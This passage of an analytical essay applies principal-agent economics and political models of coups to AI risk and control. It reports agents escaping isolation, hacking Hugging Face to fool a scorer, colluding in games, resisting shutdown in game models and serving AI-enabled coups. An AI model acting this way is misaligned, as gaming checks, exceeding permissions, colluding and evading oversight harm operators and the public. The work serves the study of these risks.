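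*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* argues against Christiano's scenario with a small example in which a powerful new optimiser had a badly incomplete objective but did no harm. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, which made a large class of optimisation problems practical to solve. He later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

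Both examples are good evidence against the idea that an incomplete proxy leads quickly and inevitably to disaster. But they also fit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model reasonably well. In that model, optimisation helps until it goes too far, and people who revise the proxy in time can keep the benefits. Societies have made many such revisions, such as the safety laws eventually imposed on factories that pursued profit at the expense of workers' safety. History is therefore consistent with proxies being safe, but also with people correcting dangerous proxies fast enough.

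Dantzig could reject the plan before carrying it out because anyone can see that 500 gallons of vinegar is too much. If the fault had been a slow-acting vitamin deficiency, he might have eaten the diet for months. Garfinkel's objection is therefore strongest for tasks where people can still judge the results for themselves. It is weaker where an AI system acts faster than people can review it, or where they need its help to see what has gone wrong. The historical record covers very few such cases. Even so, someone who predicts a break with a two-century trend ought to say what will stop the corrections from working, as Christiano tries to do in *What failure looks like*.

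### When a small difference in values is harmless

The researcher Katja Grace has argued that small differences between an AI system's values and people's need not be disastrous. We can test this with the town example. Suppose the score no longer ignores the reserves, but gives them less weight than the town does. The system then spends until it can't improve the score any further.

| Weight on reserves in the score | Final reserves ($ million) | Total value to the town |
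|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 100 |
| 80% | 42 | 99.4 |
| 50% | 25 | 93.9 |
| 25% | 0 | 75 |
| 10% | −33 | 26.1 |
| 1% | −116 | −305 |

Undervaluing the reserves by a fifth barely hurts the town. If the score undervalues them by half, the town still ends up well above the 75 points it started with. The town becomes worse off only when the reserves' weight drops below a quarter, and the damage is unlimited only when that weight is zero and the system can borrow without limit. This supports Grace and suggests that the conclusion of the theorem about incomplete proxies depends heavily on giving some attributes no weight at all.

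The principal's loss is also limited whenever the score's error is limited, however intelligent the agent is. Suppose the score is never wrong by more than 5 points about any outcome. An agent that maximises it will choose an outcome that scores at least as high as the best one. At worst, the score overrates the chosen outcome by 5 points and underrates the best one by 5, so the principal ends up at most 10 points short of the best.

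The guarantee requires the error to be small for every outcome the agent could bring about, including ones that nobody has imagined. A score can be nearly perfect in all the cases its designers tested and badly wrong for an atmosphere with a quarter less oxygen. The average error would look tiny, but a sufficiently capable agent might find the one case where it is large. Tests on familiar tasks therefore can't establish that the error is small for every outcome, as Grace's argument requires. They are more informative about an agent that stays close to familiar methods, which is another reason limiting what an agent can do may be worth some loss of performance.

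## What happens when the agent cannot be punished

Most of the limits on loss described so far assume that the agent may slack or take shortcuts but won't seize everything the principal owns. Stuart Armstrong challenged that assumption in his reply to Hanson. He argued that Hanson had looked at economics and ignored politics, and so had considered only settings where strong institutions punish agents who go too far.

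Armstrong's examples were rulers whose ministers or guardians turned on them. Edward V of England was twelve, the same age as Hanson's imaginary monarch, when his protector deposed him, took the throne as Richard III and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. The Guangxu Emperor of China was an adult when the Empress Dowager Cixi, his former regent, put him under house arrest. Each ruler lost far more than the agent's work could have been worth, so λ was well above 100%.

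Hanson answered that history contains many agency failures, but that a few examples hardly show that the problems are larger on average when agents are smarter. He added that plenty of agency research doesn't rely on enforceable contracts. Another commenter pointed out that a model can depend on institutions without mentioning them. The earlier hidden-effort example, for instance, assumed that an agent who failed couldn't just take the bonus.

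Readers of Armstrong's post objected that a list of deposed child rulers proves little, because ministers have deposed plenty of adults too. The list doesn't show whether ministers deposed child rulers more often than adult ones. If they didn't, that would be some evidence that a gap in ability between ruler and minister does no extra harm. Armstrong replied that he meant the examples to show that losing one's throne is a kind of agency problem that economists seldom list.

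### The record of European monarchs

Monarchs of any age ran a high risk of being murdered. The University of Cambridge reported in 2011 that the criminologist Manuel Eisner had studied the deaths of 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. He found that 15% were murdered, or about ten murders for every 1,000 years of rule.

That rate matters for Hanson's claim about averages. In the earlier example, the child monarch did better on average with a brilliant minister than with a dull one, despite a 1% chance that the brilliant one would seize the kingdom. That advantage disappears once the chance of a seizure exceeds about 1.6%. Eisner's 15% is nearly ten times as high, although it counts murders by anyone, including rival claimants and foreign enemies, and leaves out rulers who lost the throne but survived.

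In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800, and found that fewer were deposed in states practising primogeniture, where the eldest son inherits. In the working-paper version, they put the risk of deposition several times higher in monarchies without it. They attribute this to the incentives of the people around the throne. Without a known heir, nobles have little reason to stay loyal to an ageing king who can't reward them after his death. An heir whom the king picks from among powerful adults may not want to wait, whereas a young son has time to wait and everyone else can unite behind him as the successor.

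Primogeniture seems to have made depositions less common, even though it can put a child on the throne where an election, or succession by the late king's brother, would have produced an adult. If children's inability to judge their ministers had been the main danger, one might expect it to have made depositions more common. The finding supports Armstrong's view that institutions matter a great deal and Hanson's view that a gap in ability matters less. The evidence is indirect, though, and the states that adopted primogeniture may have been more stable for other reasons.

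None of these studies compares children with adults. History Today's *Minor Monarchs* reports that between 500 and 1500 nearly 100 rulers in Europe and Byzantium came to the throne before the age of 15, and that a child's succession did not inevitably lead to instability. Even a complete count of what happened to them might not settle the question. If a typical minority lasted six years, 100 child rulers would account for about 600 years of rule, and at Eisner's average rate about six of them would have been murdered before they grew up. Nine murders instead of six could easily be chance. A higher rate among children would also be hard to interpret, because a child couldn't lead an army and often had ambitious adult relatives.

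### Why an abler minister may be likelier to betray

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, presents a model in which more competent agents are more dangerous. It was published eight years before Hanson wrote that the literature contained no such finding. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls it the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. The ruler in the model relies on a vizier, or chief minister, for protection against enemies. According to McMahon and Slantchev's *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), a more competent vizier is better at judging how strong an enemy is, which makes betrayal more tempting. The ruler therefore hires someone less competent, who is easier to keep loyal.

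A simplified example shows why. Suppose an enemy offers the vizier a reward worth 100 to stand aside. Half of all enemies are strong and will win if the vizier accepts. The other half are weak and will lose anyway, and the ruler will then execute the vizier, which the vizier counts as a loss of 200. A dull vizier who can't tell the two apart would lose 50 on average by accepting, and so stays loyal. A vizier who can always tell accepts only strong enemies' offers and collects 100 each time.

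Harsher punishment doesn't deter the second vizier, because he betrays the ruler only when he won't face it. If he judges enemies correctly 90% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 900 to deter him. At 99% it has to exceed 9,900, and it rises without limit as his judgement improves. This reverses the earlier result on monitoring, where a severe enough penalty could make even a tiny chance of detection sufficient. That result assumed that the agent couldn't predict when it would be safe to misbehave, and that the principal could still punish it afterwards.

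The vizier's aims stay the same throughout the example, so the model contradicts Hanson's third premise even if we take "other things equal" literally. But it doesn't show that losses are catastrophic. The ruler knows the danger and can hire a less clever vizier, do without one or pay more for loyalty, so the option to refuse still limits the loss on average. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (Moscow Times, 2013), by one of the model's authors, calls it a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise estimates.

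Choosing dull agents is also dangerous. In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, a ruler who represses opponents is less likely to fall but has more to lose from falling, so the ruler cares even more about loyalty and less about competence. Better-informed subordinates then cannot prevent a terrible decision, such as Mao's Great Leap Forward. People who used only weak AI systems because they feared strong ones might likewise miss advice that could have prevented a disaster.

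### What keeps a strong army loyal

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow one. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. McMahon and Slantchev cite a count of 260 coups between 1919 and 2004, nearly 9% of leadership changes in that period. But they argue that the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a general who seizes power also inherits the ruler's enemies.

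In their model, the ruler chooses a general of ability θ and gives him resources *m*, so that the army has a strength of *s* = θ*m*. The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1, and a coup succeeds with probability *s*/(*s* + 1). An outside threat of size *T* then arrives, and the army defeats it with probability *s*/(*s* + *T*). If the regime survives, a loyal general enjoys a benefit *b*, while a general who has taken over enjoys the full benefit of ruling, which is 1. Attempting a coup costs *c*. The general stays loyal if

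*b* × *s*/(*s* + *T*) ≥ *s*/(*s* + 1) × *s*/(*s* + *T*) − *c*.

Suppose the army's strength is 4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1. A coup would then succeed 80% of the time.

| Size of the outside threat | Chance the army defeats it | General's payoff from loyalty | General's payoff from a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 33% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 25% | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The general rebels when the threat is small and stays loyal when the threat is larger than 8. A dangerous enemy makes power less valuable but doesn't change the cost of seizing it.

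A ruler who knows the size of the threat can always prevent a coup by keeping the army small enough, though it may then be too weak to defeat the enemy. It also helps to choose generals from groups that already do well under the regime, as Saddam Hussein did with Sunni Arabs. Whatever the threat, the ruler picks the most competent general available, because an officer with twice the ability needs only half the resources to reach the same strength and is no more dangerous. Hanson said something similar about the child monarch's ministers. McMahon and Slantchev criticise Egorov and Sonin for treating competence as unrelated to the ability to defeat the enemy, which understates what a ruler loses by choosing less competent ministers.

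The two models differ because ability gives Egorov and Sonin's agent knowledge that the ruler lacks, while it gives McMahon and Slantchev's agent strength, which the ruler can offset by cutting the budget. When McMahon and Slantchev let the general know more about the threat than the ruler does, the danger returns. For example, a ruler who expects a threat of 12 might build an army of strength 4, and the general might stage a coup after learning that the true threat is only 4. The ruler could guard against this by preparing only for small threats, but would then be badly exposed to a large one.

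In an erratum to the paper, McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies which found that coups are less likely when a country is at war or in a crisis. This fits the model, although rulers at war may also watch their generals more closely.

Real rulers have used many other safeguards, such as rival armed forces, scattered units, and rules that make officers communicate through headquarters. Plotters also have to recruit other officers in secret and persuade the remaining units to stand aside. Coups can still succeed. Milton Obote of Uganda demoted General Idi Amin after coming to fear him, and Amin overthrew him anyway.

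Some of this carries over to AI. An operator can limit an agent's resources, such as computing power, permissions and access to money, and this is safer the better the operator understands what the agent could do with them. But AI agents may come to know much more than their operators about which attacks would work. Judging by the models, this kind of knowledge is more dangerous than ability in general.

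### Promises that keep officials loyal

Rulers have also secured loyalty by promising future rewards. Myerson (2015), in *Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy*, models governors who serve a prince and might rebel or enrich themselves through hidden corruption. The cheapest way to deter them is to postpone their rewards, because a governor still waiting for a fortune has a lot to lose.

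Suppose rebellion would bring a governor 100 on average. To deter it, the prince must always owe the governor at least 100, which the governor would lose by rebelling. But a prince who owes that much is tempted to accuse the governor falsely and keep the money. If governors trust the prince to repay only debts of up to 80, the promise of a later reward no longer deters rebellion. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, treats this temptation to deny costly debts to past supporters as a central problem of politics. This temptation gives even a selfish ruler a reason to accept constitutional limits, because a ruler whose promises people believe can keep officials loyal more cheaply.

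Myerson finds that in the long run the high officials can become an entrenched aristocracy with low turnover and large claims on the state. The prince keeps the throne, so the arrangement prevents the kind of loss Armstrong described, but it does so by giving the agents a lasting share of what the prince controls. The same method would work with AI agents only if they had reason to believe people's promises and cared about the rewards.

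### Coups that need fewer people

Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* treats the loss of control over an AI system as a kind of coup, in which the managers of a firm or an army stop responding to its owners. If an AI system that schedules taxis stopped sending them to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI system running an entire firm or army could do substantial damage before investors or the government cut off its supplies. But people already face this risk from human managers and generals, and Hanson thinks the usual methods mostly contain it.

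This is a fair description of firms in countries with strong courts. It is less accurate for armies, since 260 coups in 85 years is about three a year. Containment also depends on many people who could refuse to cooperate. When managers defy a firm's owners, its bank can freeze the accounts and its staff can follow the court's orders instead of the managers'. Coup plotters face similar refusals. If they need 500 officers, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that nobody reports it is below 1%, compared with about 90% if they need only ten.

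Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. Today even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. Forethought, a research organisation, considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and cyberattack, together with robots that can replace soldiers. It identifies three ways in which these could make coups easier:

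- A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader. In one of its scenarios, a country under military pressure rushes to deploy robot soldiers, and their developers never make clear whether the law or the head of state takes priority.
- Someone inside an AI company could train systems to be secretly loyal to them. Those systems might then help to build their successors, and pass the loyalty on until it reached military systems.
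- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons or take over military robots by hacking. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

In most of these scenarios, the AI system serves its immediate principal faithfully. The unfaithful agent is the president or executive who gives the orders, and the public bears the loss. So a coup of this kind doesn't require misaligned AI, although Forethought notes that leaders might unknowingly use deceptive systems that later seize power for themselves. Misaligned systems acting on their own would also benefit from needing fewer human collaborators.

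Forethought proposes remedies meant to recreate the need for cooperation. Governments would buy military AI systems from several suppliers, and no single person would control enough of them to stage a coup. Developers would audit models for secret loyalties and train them to follow the law. These measures are plausible, but a leader with enough power could remove some of them. Forethought accepts this but argues that a leader is less likely to consider a coup if no clear opportunity arises.

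Myerson (2026) worries that AI could weaken the same dependence on people. *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* divides workers into networkers, who handle information and could work from home during the pandemic, and caretakers, who look after things in person. Technology greatly increased the share of networkers in the twentieth century, and Myerson suggests that this large, literate middle class may have helped democracy to spread. AI could replace networkers, leaving larger organisations in the hands of fewer people. Myerson describes all such predictions as informed speculation, but if this one is right, leaders will need fewer supporters and so will have less reason to keep their promises to anyone.

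### Damage that nobody can pay for

Hanson prefers relying on the law to relying on AI systems' goodwill. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compared a future with vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Pensioners have few skills to offer, so they mostly want the locals to respect their property. Hanson thought people could live comfortably on their savings for a long time if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people.

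The argument has some force, because a robot that stole from people would undermine rules that protected its own property. But it depends on robots being unable or unwilling to respect each other's property while taking people's. European settlers in North America enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. Christiano told Hanson that property rights aren't that secure.

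Hanson recommends liability insurance for harm to bystanders. People worry much less about other people's cars once the owners can show they have enough insurance to pay for any damage. This works well for cars because an insurer can pay for almost any crash and can charge reckless drivers more.

Liability insurance works badly for harms larger than anyone's assets. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, while its developer and insurer together could pay at most $50 billion. The average damage is $100 billion a year, but the average payout is only $500 million, so insurance priced to cover the payout would reflect 0.5% of the risk. The companies behind the agent thus have the same limited liability problem as the agent itself. If the damage destroyed the courts or the insurers, the payout would be zero.

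One response is to charge developers much more for smaller accidents that could have been far worse. Hanson's *Foom Liability* (2023) proposes multiplying the damages when an accident shows warning signs, such as deception by the AI system, and requiring developers to carry insurance. Salib and Goldstein (2026) cite a similar case for strict liability and punitive damages by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil. If the system in the example caused ten smaller accidents a year, an extra $10 billion in damages for each would add up to the full $100 billion. The developer couldn't pay that much for long, so it would have to make the system safer or switch it off.

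This improves on ordinary liability because the penalty comes while someone can still pay it and a court can still collect it. But it works only if small accidents come first and courts recognise which ones were near misses. If an agent behaved well until it could seize control, courts would have no earlier accident to penalise.

### Why penalties may not deter an AI agent

Liability gives companies a reason to control their AI agents but doesn't deter the agents themselves. Kolt finds problems with each of the three main methods of governing human agents.

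Incentives work on people because people want money and status. An AI agent pursues whatever its training has led it to pursue, which may not include either. Developers could try to make it care about its own finances, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to solve. An agent that valued its freedom might fear a penalty, but it might also resist being switched off for the same reason. Incentives also do little about incompetence. If a customer service agent misstates a refund policy because the case is unfamiliar, the threat of a fine won't make it more accurate.

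Monitoring is difficult when agents work faster than people can follow, or make business decisions whose quality nobody can judge at the time. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they may fail in the same ways, and people who trust them may become less careful. Even when monitoring identifies misconduct, someone still has to act on it.

Enforcement against a human agent usually means dismissal, a legal penalty or a damaged reputation. Dismissing an AI agent is easy when it books restaurants, but may do serious harm when a hospital or a power grid depends on it. Dismissal may be impossible if the agent can resist. Legal penalties and a damaged reputation have no obvious effect on an agent that doesn't care about them.

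Kolt's argument shows that people can't simply transfer the usual methods to AI agents. It is a weaker reason to expect large losses, because operators have powers over software that no employer has over staff. They can test an agent thousands of times before using it, restore an earlier version, or retrain it. An agent that has no interests of its own needs no deterrent. The difficult case is an agent that has goals its operators don't share, would act against the operators to pursue them, and can avoid being retrained.

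### Giving AI agents something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, address that case. They assume that AI systems are at least partly misaligned, can reason strategically and have moderate power, meaning they could do serious harm but might lose an all-out conflict with people. Companies now own the AI systems they make. A company has good reason to shut down or retrain a misaligned system, and the system has good reason to prevent that. Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game. An attack by people includes shutting the system down, and an attack by the AI means permanently disabling people. Each cell below gives the AI's payoff first and people's second.

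| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Both sides would be better off leaving each other alone than fighting. But each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000. This is the standard prisoner's dilemma. The result depends only on the order of the payoffs, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game.

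Threatening the AI with penalties doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. It risks no heavier penalty by doing more harm, just as a thief who already faces hanging risks none by committing murder.

A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only under narrow conditions. Suppose people still make the AI work for them but treat it better, which transfers some of their 5,000 to the AI. The AI prefers obeying to fighting only if it receives more than 1,000, and people prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if they keep more than 3,000, so any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 would work. But if a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people could give up less than 999, and no transfer would work. The AI would also have to believe that people wouldn't withdraw the right later, which is the problem Myerson's prince has with the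 governors.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue, as companies can. A contract to keep the peace would be useless, because nobody could enforce it after one side had destroyed the other. But courts can enforce small deals, such as trading computing power for a new cancer treatment. Each deal leaves both sides slightly better off, and an attack would end all future deals.

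Suppose trade brings each side an extra 100 a year indefinitely. If both discount future gains at 4% a year, this trade is worth 2,500 today, which raises the value of peace to 5,500 for each side, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. If they discount the future at 10%, trade is worth only 1,000, and a surprise attack is still the better choice. Even at 4%, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. In this simple version, trade makes peace possible between patient sides that trust each other, but it doesn't rule out war.

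The proposal fits the earlier result that an agent with something to lose is easier to motivate. It also fits McMahon and Slantchev's model. An AI system that expects its owners to replace it gets almost nothing from loyalty, so *b* is close to zero. With *b* that low, the outside threat in the example above would have to exceed 28, instead of 8, to keep the general loyal. Raising *b* to 0.6 would lower that threshold to 4.

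But property gives an agent strength as well as something to lose. If the rights that raised *b* to 0.6 also let the general double the army's strength from 4 to 8, the threshold would rise to about 15, and he would rebel in more situations than he did at the start. An AI system could similarly spend its earnings on computing power, security or political influence. Whether rights make people safer therefore depends on whether the AI's gains from peace grow faster than its chance of winning a conflict.

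Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument depends on a balance of power. People can switch off a weak system, so they don't need to give it a reason to cooperate. A system that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and have no reason to fear them. Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to stay between these extremes for a long time, partly because of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, and AI systems might likewise gain by leaving some work to people. Comparative advantage implies that people would have something to sell, but what they sell might not be worth much. If an AI system could replace human workers with cheap copies of itself, it might gain far more by taking people's resources than by trading with them.

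## Whether rival AI agents would check one another

People who can't punish an agent themselves may be able to rely on its rivals. A rival may offer to do the same work for less, although in the hidden-effort model this doesn't always remove the rent. A rival may also notice slacking that the principal would miss, as one roofer can judge another's work. And if an agent tries to seize what the principal owns, other agents may resist because they would also lose if it succeeded.

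Rival AI agents will check one another only if each gains more from reporting the others than from colluding with them. Suppose two bookkeepers check each other's accounts for an owner who understands neither set. Each saves $100 a month by cutting corners, and both would lose that saving if either reported the other. If they expect to work together for another 20 months, reporting costs each of them $2,000 in future savings, so neither will do it for a $500 reward. If the owner changes the pairing every three months, reporting costs at most $300, and the same reward is large enough.

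### AI competitors and AI advisers

Competition is central to Hanson's case in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* People mostly help and harm each other through roles such as employer, supplier and soldier, and Hanson expected AI systems to do the same as they took over those roles. Competition limits the harm today, since armies restrain each other and tenants can leave landlords who exploit them. AIs might be smarter than people, but they would face AI competitors, and people would have AI advisers. Hanson added that firms and governments are already far more intelligent than any individual, yet their taking over many roles in the last few centuries doesn't seem to have left people much worse off.

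The comparison with firms and governments is imperfect because they consist of people, who can refuse orders or tell outsiders what is going on. The argument also assumes that many suppliers sell AI systems of similar ability, and that these improve gradually. Even then, switching to another system helps only if the new one is better, and if developers train their systems in similar ways, the systems may share a flaw. An AI adviser also has an agency problem of its own. It can protect people from another AI only if it can spot the other's misconduct and has no reason to keep quiet about it.

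### Colonial powers, horses and Atlantis

Hanson thought it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would merge into a single system and so escape competition. Kokotajlo replied that they wouldn't need to merge, because European powers fought one another constantly and still divided up much of Africa, Asia and the Americas. He also cited AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that 20 superintelligent AIs with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

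Some AIs could instead side with people against another AI. Kokotajlo expected such alliances to be temporary, because AIs would keep gaining power while people didn't, until people were more of a burden than a help. He also thought rival factions might never form, since the AIs might all be copies of one model or have similar values.

A simple example supports this argument but also shows a gap in it. Suppose people own 80% of the world's wealth and two AIs own 10% each, and any two of the three can overpower the other. If the AIs combine against people and split the wealth they take equally, each gains 40 percentage points. An AI that joins people against the other AI gains at most 10, so people are the natural target because they have the most to take. But once people have been overpowered, each AI faces the other with no possible ally. An AI that expected to lose that contest would do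 better to defend people now.

In the colonial analogy, rivalry among the strong often wasn't enough to protect the weak, though there were exceptions. Siam stayed independent partly because it was a useful buffer between British and French colonies, but it still lost territory to both powers. The analogy is a weaker guide to how the stronger side gains its position, since colonisers arrived as outsiders with homes and loyalties elsewhere.

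Kokotajlo also compared people's future position to that of horses, which humans came to dominate. Hanson answered that he could believe AIs would become powerful, but not that they would naturally form a coalition against people. He said that horses are much worse than humans at coordinating, and that they didn't build humans or bring them into a horse society where each human started out serving a particular horse.

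The horse analogy is relevant here because Kokotajlo thought that horses had lost their position through poor coordination, and that people coordinate badly compared with AIs. But unlike horses, people have courts and armies, and they can retrain or delete software. Kokotajlo accepted that building the AIs gives people a huge advantage, but only if they use it to align the AIs or limit what the AIs can do.

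To argue that it isn't much of a safeguard for AIs to start out as servants, Kokotajlo imagined Atlantis, an island that Europeans discover in 1500. Cliffs protect it from invasion, so Europeans can enter only with permission. The Atlanteans buy European slaves and hire European craftsmen and servants. Their religion lets them use European technology but forbids them to learn how it works or to speak a European language, just as people may be able to use advanced AIs' inventions even if they can't follow the research. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run nearly the whole economy, including its management and research. Hanson's arguments would imply that the Atlanteans are still safely in charge, because the change was gradual and the Europeans began in their service. Kokotajlo thought history made this very implausible.

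This thought experiment directly addresses Hanson's point about horses, but its ending is Kokotajlo's judgement about an invented case. It also assumes part of what Hanson doubted by giving the Europeans a common background and interests separate from their employers'. Developers, by contrast, try to train AI systems to want what people want. If that training fails and people can no longer follow what the systems are doing, a history of service would probably protect people very little. But Atlantis doesn't show that AIs working for different owners would see themselves as on the same side.

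Kokotajlo expected AIs to coordinate well partly because they might read each other's source code. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe economic research on this possibility. Suppose two programs play a prisoner's dilemma once, and each can read the other before choosing. If both follow the rule "cooperate only if the other program is identical to this one", both cooperate, and neither side gains by switching to a different program. But Hadfield and Koh stress how opaque today's AI systems are. Reading another system's code might reveal little about its goals, unless the two systems are copies. Kokotajlo allowed that developers might be able to train AIs to betray one another, but didn't expect this to happen by default.

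### The king next door

Christiano answered Hanson's example of the child monarch by arguing that competition between principals can make matters worse, even if competition between agents helps. If a neighbouring king gets much smarter advisers, the rivalry between the kingdoms becomes too complex for the child to understand, so the child has to defer more to advisers and give up more influence. Hanson replied that anyone who thought two competitors would both be worse off with a smarter pool of agents should offer a concrete model.

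A small game has the form Christiano described. Each ruler starts with 100. A ruler who hands control to brilliant advisers loses 20 in influence but captures 30 from the other kingdom. Each cell gives the child's payoff first and the neighbour's second.

| | Neighbour keeps control | Neighbour hands over control |
|---|---|---|
| Child keeps control | 100 and 100 | 70 and 110 |
| Child hands over control | 110 and 70 | 80 and 80 |

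This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each ruler gains 10 by handing over control, so both do, and each ends up with 80 instead of the 100 they would have had without brilliant advisers. Each ruler's loss is still bounded, because a ruler who kept control while the other handed it over would have only 70.

The game assumes that the rulers can't enforce a treaty and that the advisers only take from the other kingdom. Suppose the advisers also raise output at home by *g*. Both rulers still hand over control, but each ends up with 80 + *g*, so they are worse off only if *g* is less than 20. Advisers who doubled the harvest would probably make both rulers better off, as Hanson expected. The result depends on how much of the advisers' value comes at the other kingdom's expense, and on how highly the rulers value control for its own sake. Christiano puts great weight on influence over the future,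 which makes the trap more likely.

Hadfield and Koh describe a related danger in bargaining. You can gain by sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than you are. People can shape a human negotiator's preferences only so far, but they might be able to choose an AI agent's much more freely. Suppose a seller would accept $8,000 for a car and a buyer would pay $10,000. If each sends an agent that insists on at least $1,500 of the $2,000 difference, there is no sale, and both principals lose even though their agents followed instructions. Hadfield and Koh call this possibility a "race to the bottom". Their argument partly answers Hanson's request for a model, though the harm comes from how easily people can shape their agents, not from how intelligent the agents are.

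### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on cybersecurity problems. The company meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged, and on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

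Many of the agents were given problems that couldn't be solved as intended. They soon worked out how to produce the answers anyway, but they mistakenly believed that OpenAI was using an automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In a quick automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 21 showed a wish to help the other agents.

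The agents cooperated more than self-interest would explain. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ruined their own chances of success with experiments that might help the others. METR noticed no free-riding, though the agents sometimes came into conflict. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their instructions, but only about three to six considered alerting people, and none did. Among the few exceptions to this solidarity, one agent decided not to take part, and another dropped a plan to email a stranger for access to data after a fellow agent objected.

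The agents hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer when Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Three days later, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruders had accessed a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but that there was no evidence of tampering with public models.

Hugging Face's response fits Hanson's prediction that people would have AI on their side. AI-assisted monitoring raised the alarm, and AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But the company first tried commercial models, and their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it had to run an openly available model on its own computers.

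Luck may also have helped contain the attack. Many of the agents, including its most important organisers, stopped running early on 12 July, and METR thinks an outside process unexpectedly ended their runs. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't discover what its agents had done until about a week after the breach. The agents also broke into several other services, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

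The incident is a poor test of whether rival AIs would work together. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes it mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Most of the agents were therefore copies of one model, and none of them had anything to gain from another's failure. OpenAI also trains its agents to communicate, although not in the way they did during the incident.

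Even so, hundreds of agents with separate tasks cooperated without anyone telling them to, which makes Kokotajlo's worry about copies of one model more credible. Their cooperation is much weaker evidence that agents would form a coalition against people, because they were trying to pass a test and METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive humans.

### When colluding pays

Experiments with competing agents come closer to the situation Hanson had in mind. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered AI players in four-player games a secret alliance with one other player. The pair would get either a private channel or strategic hints, which the offer described as unfair to the others. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but when the offer did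 not mention unfairness, they accepted between 49% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of help.

An alliance needs two willing members, so a single refusal can block it. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret hints but chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time, and only 3% of these alliances went ahead. This gives some support to the idea that AIs would check one another, though an agent that learned who refuses could ask someone else. The stakes were also artificial, since the agents lost nothing by colluding and were instructed to maximise their points. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed that instruction, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14% of the time, but the eight openly available models behaved as before.

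Collusion is harder when each agent can profit by betraying the others, as in price-fixing. Suppose two sellers each earn $50 a week by keeping prices high. Either could earn $80 by undercutting the other for a week, but the price war that followed would leave both with $30 a week. Undercutting gains $30 once and loses $20 in every later week. If δ is the value a seller puts on a dollar next week compared with one today, the high price lasts only if

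20δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 30,

which means that δ must be at least 0.6. An impatient seller will undercut. So will one that doesn't expect the other to notice.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using language models that repeatedly set prices and had no instructions to collude. All the agents were patient unless marked otherwise in the table.

| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
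|---|---|
| Two alike | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

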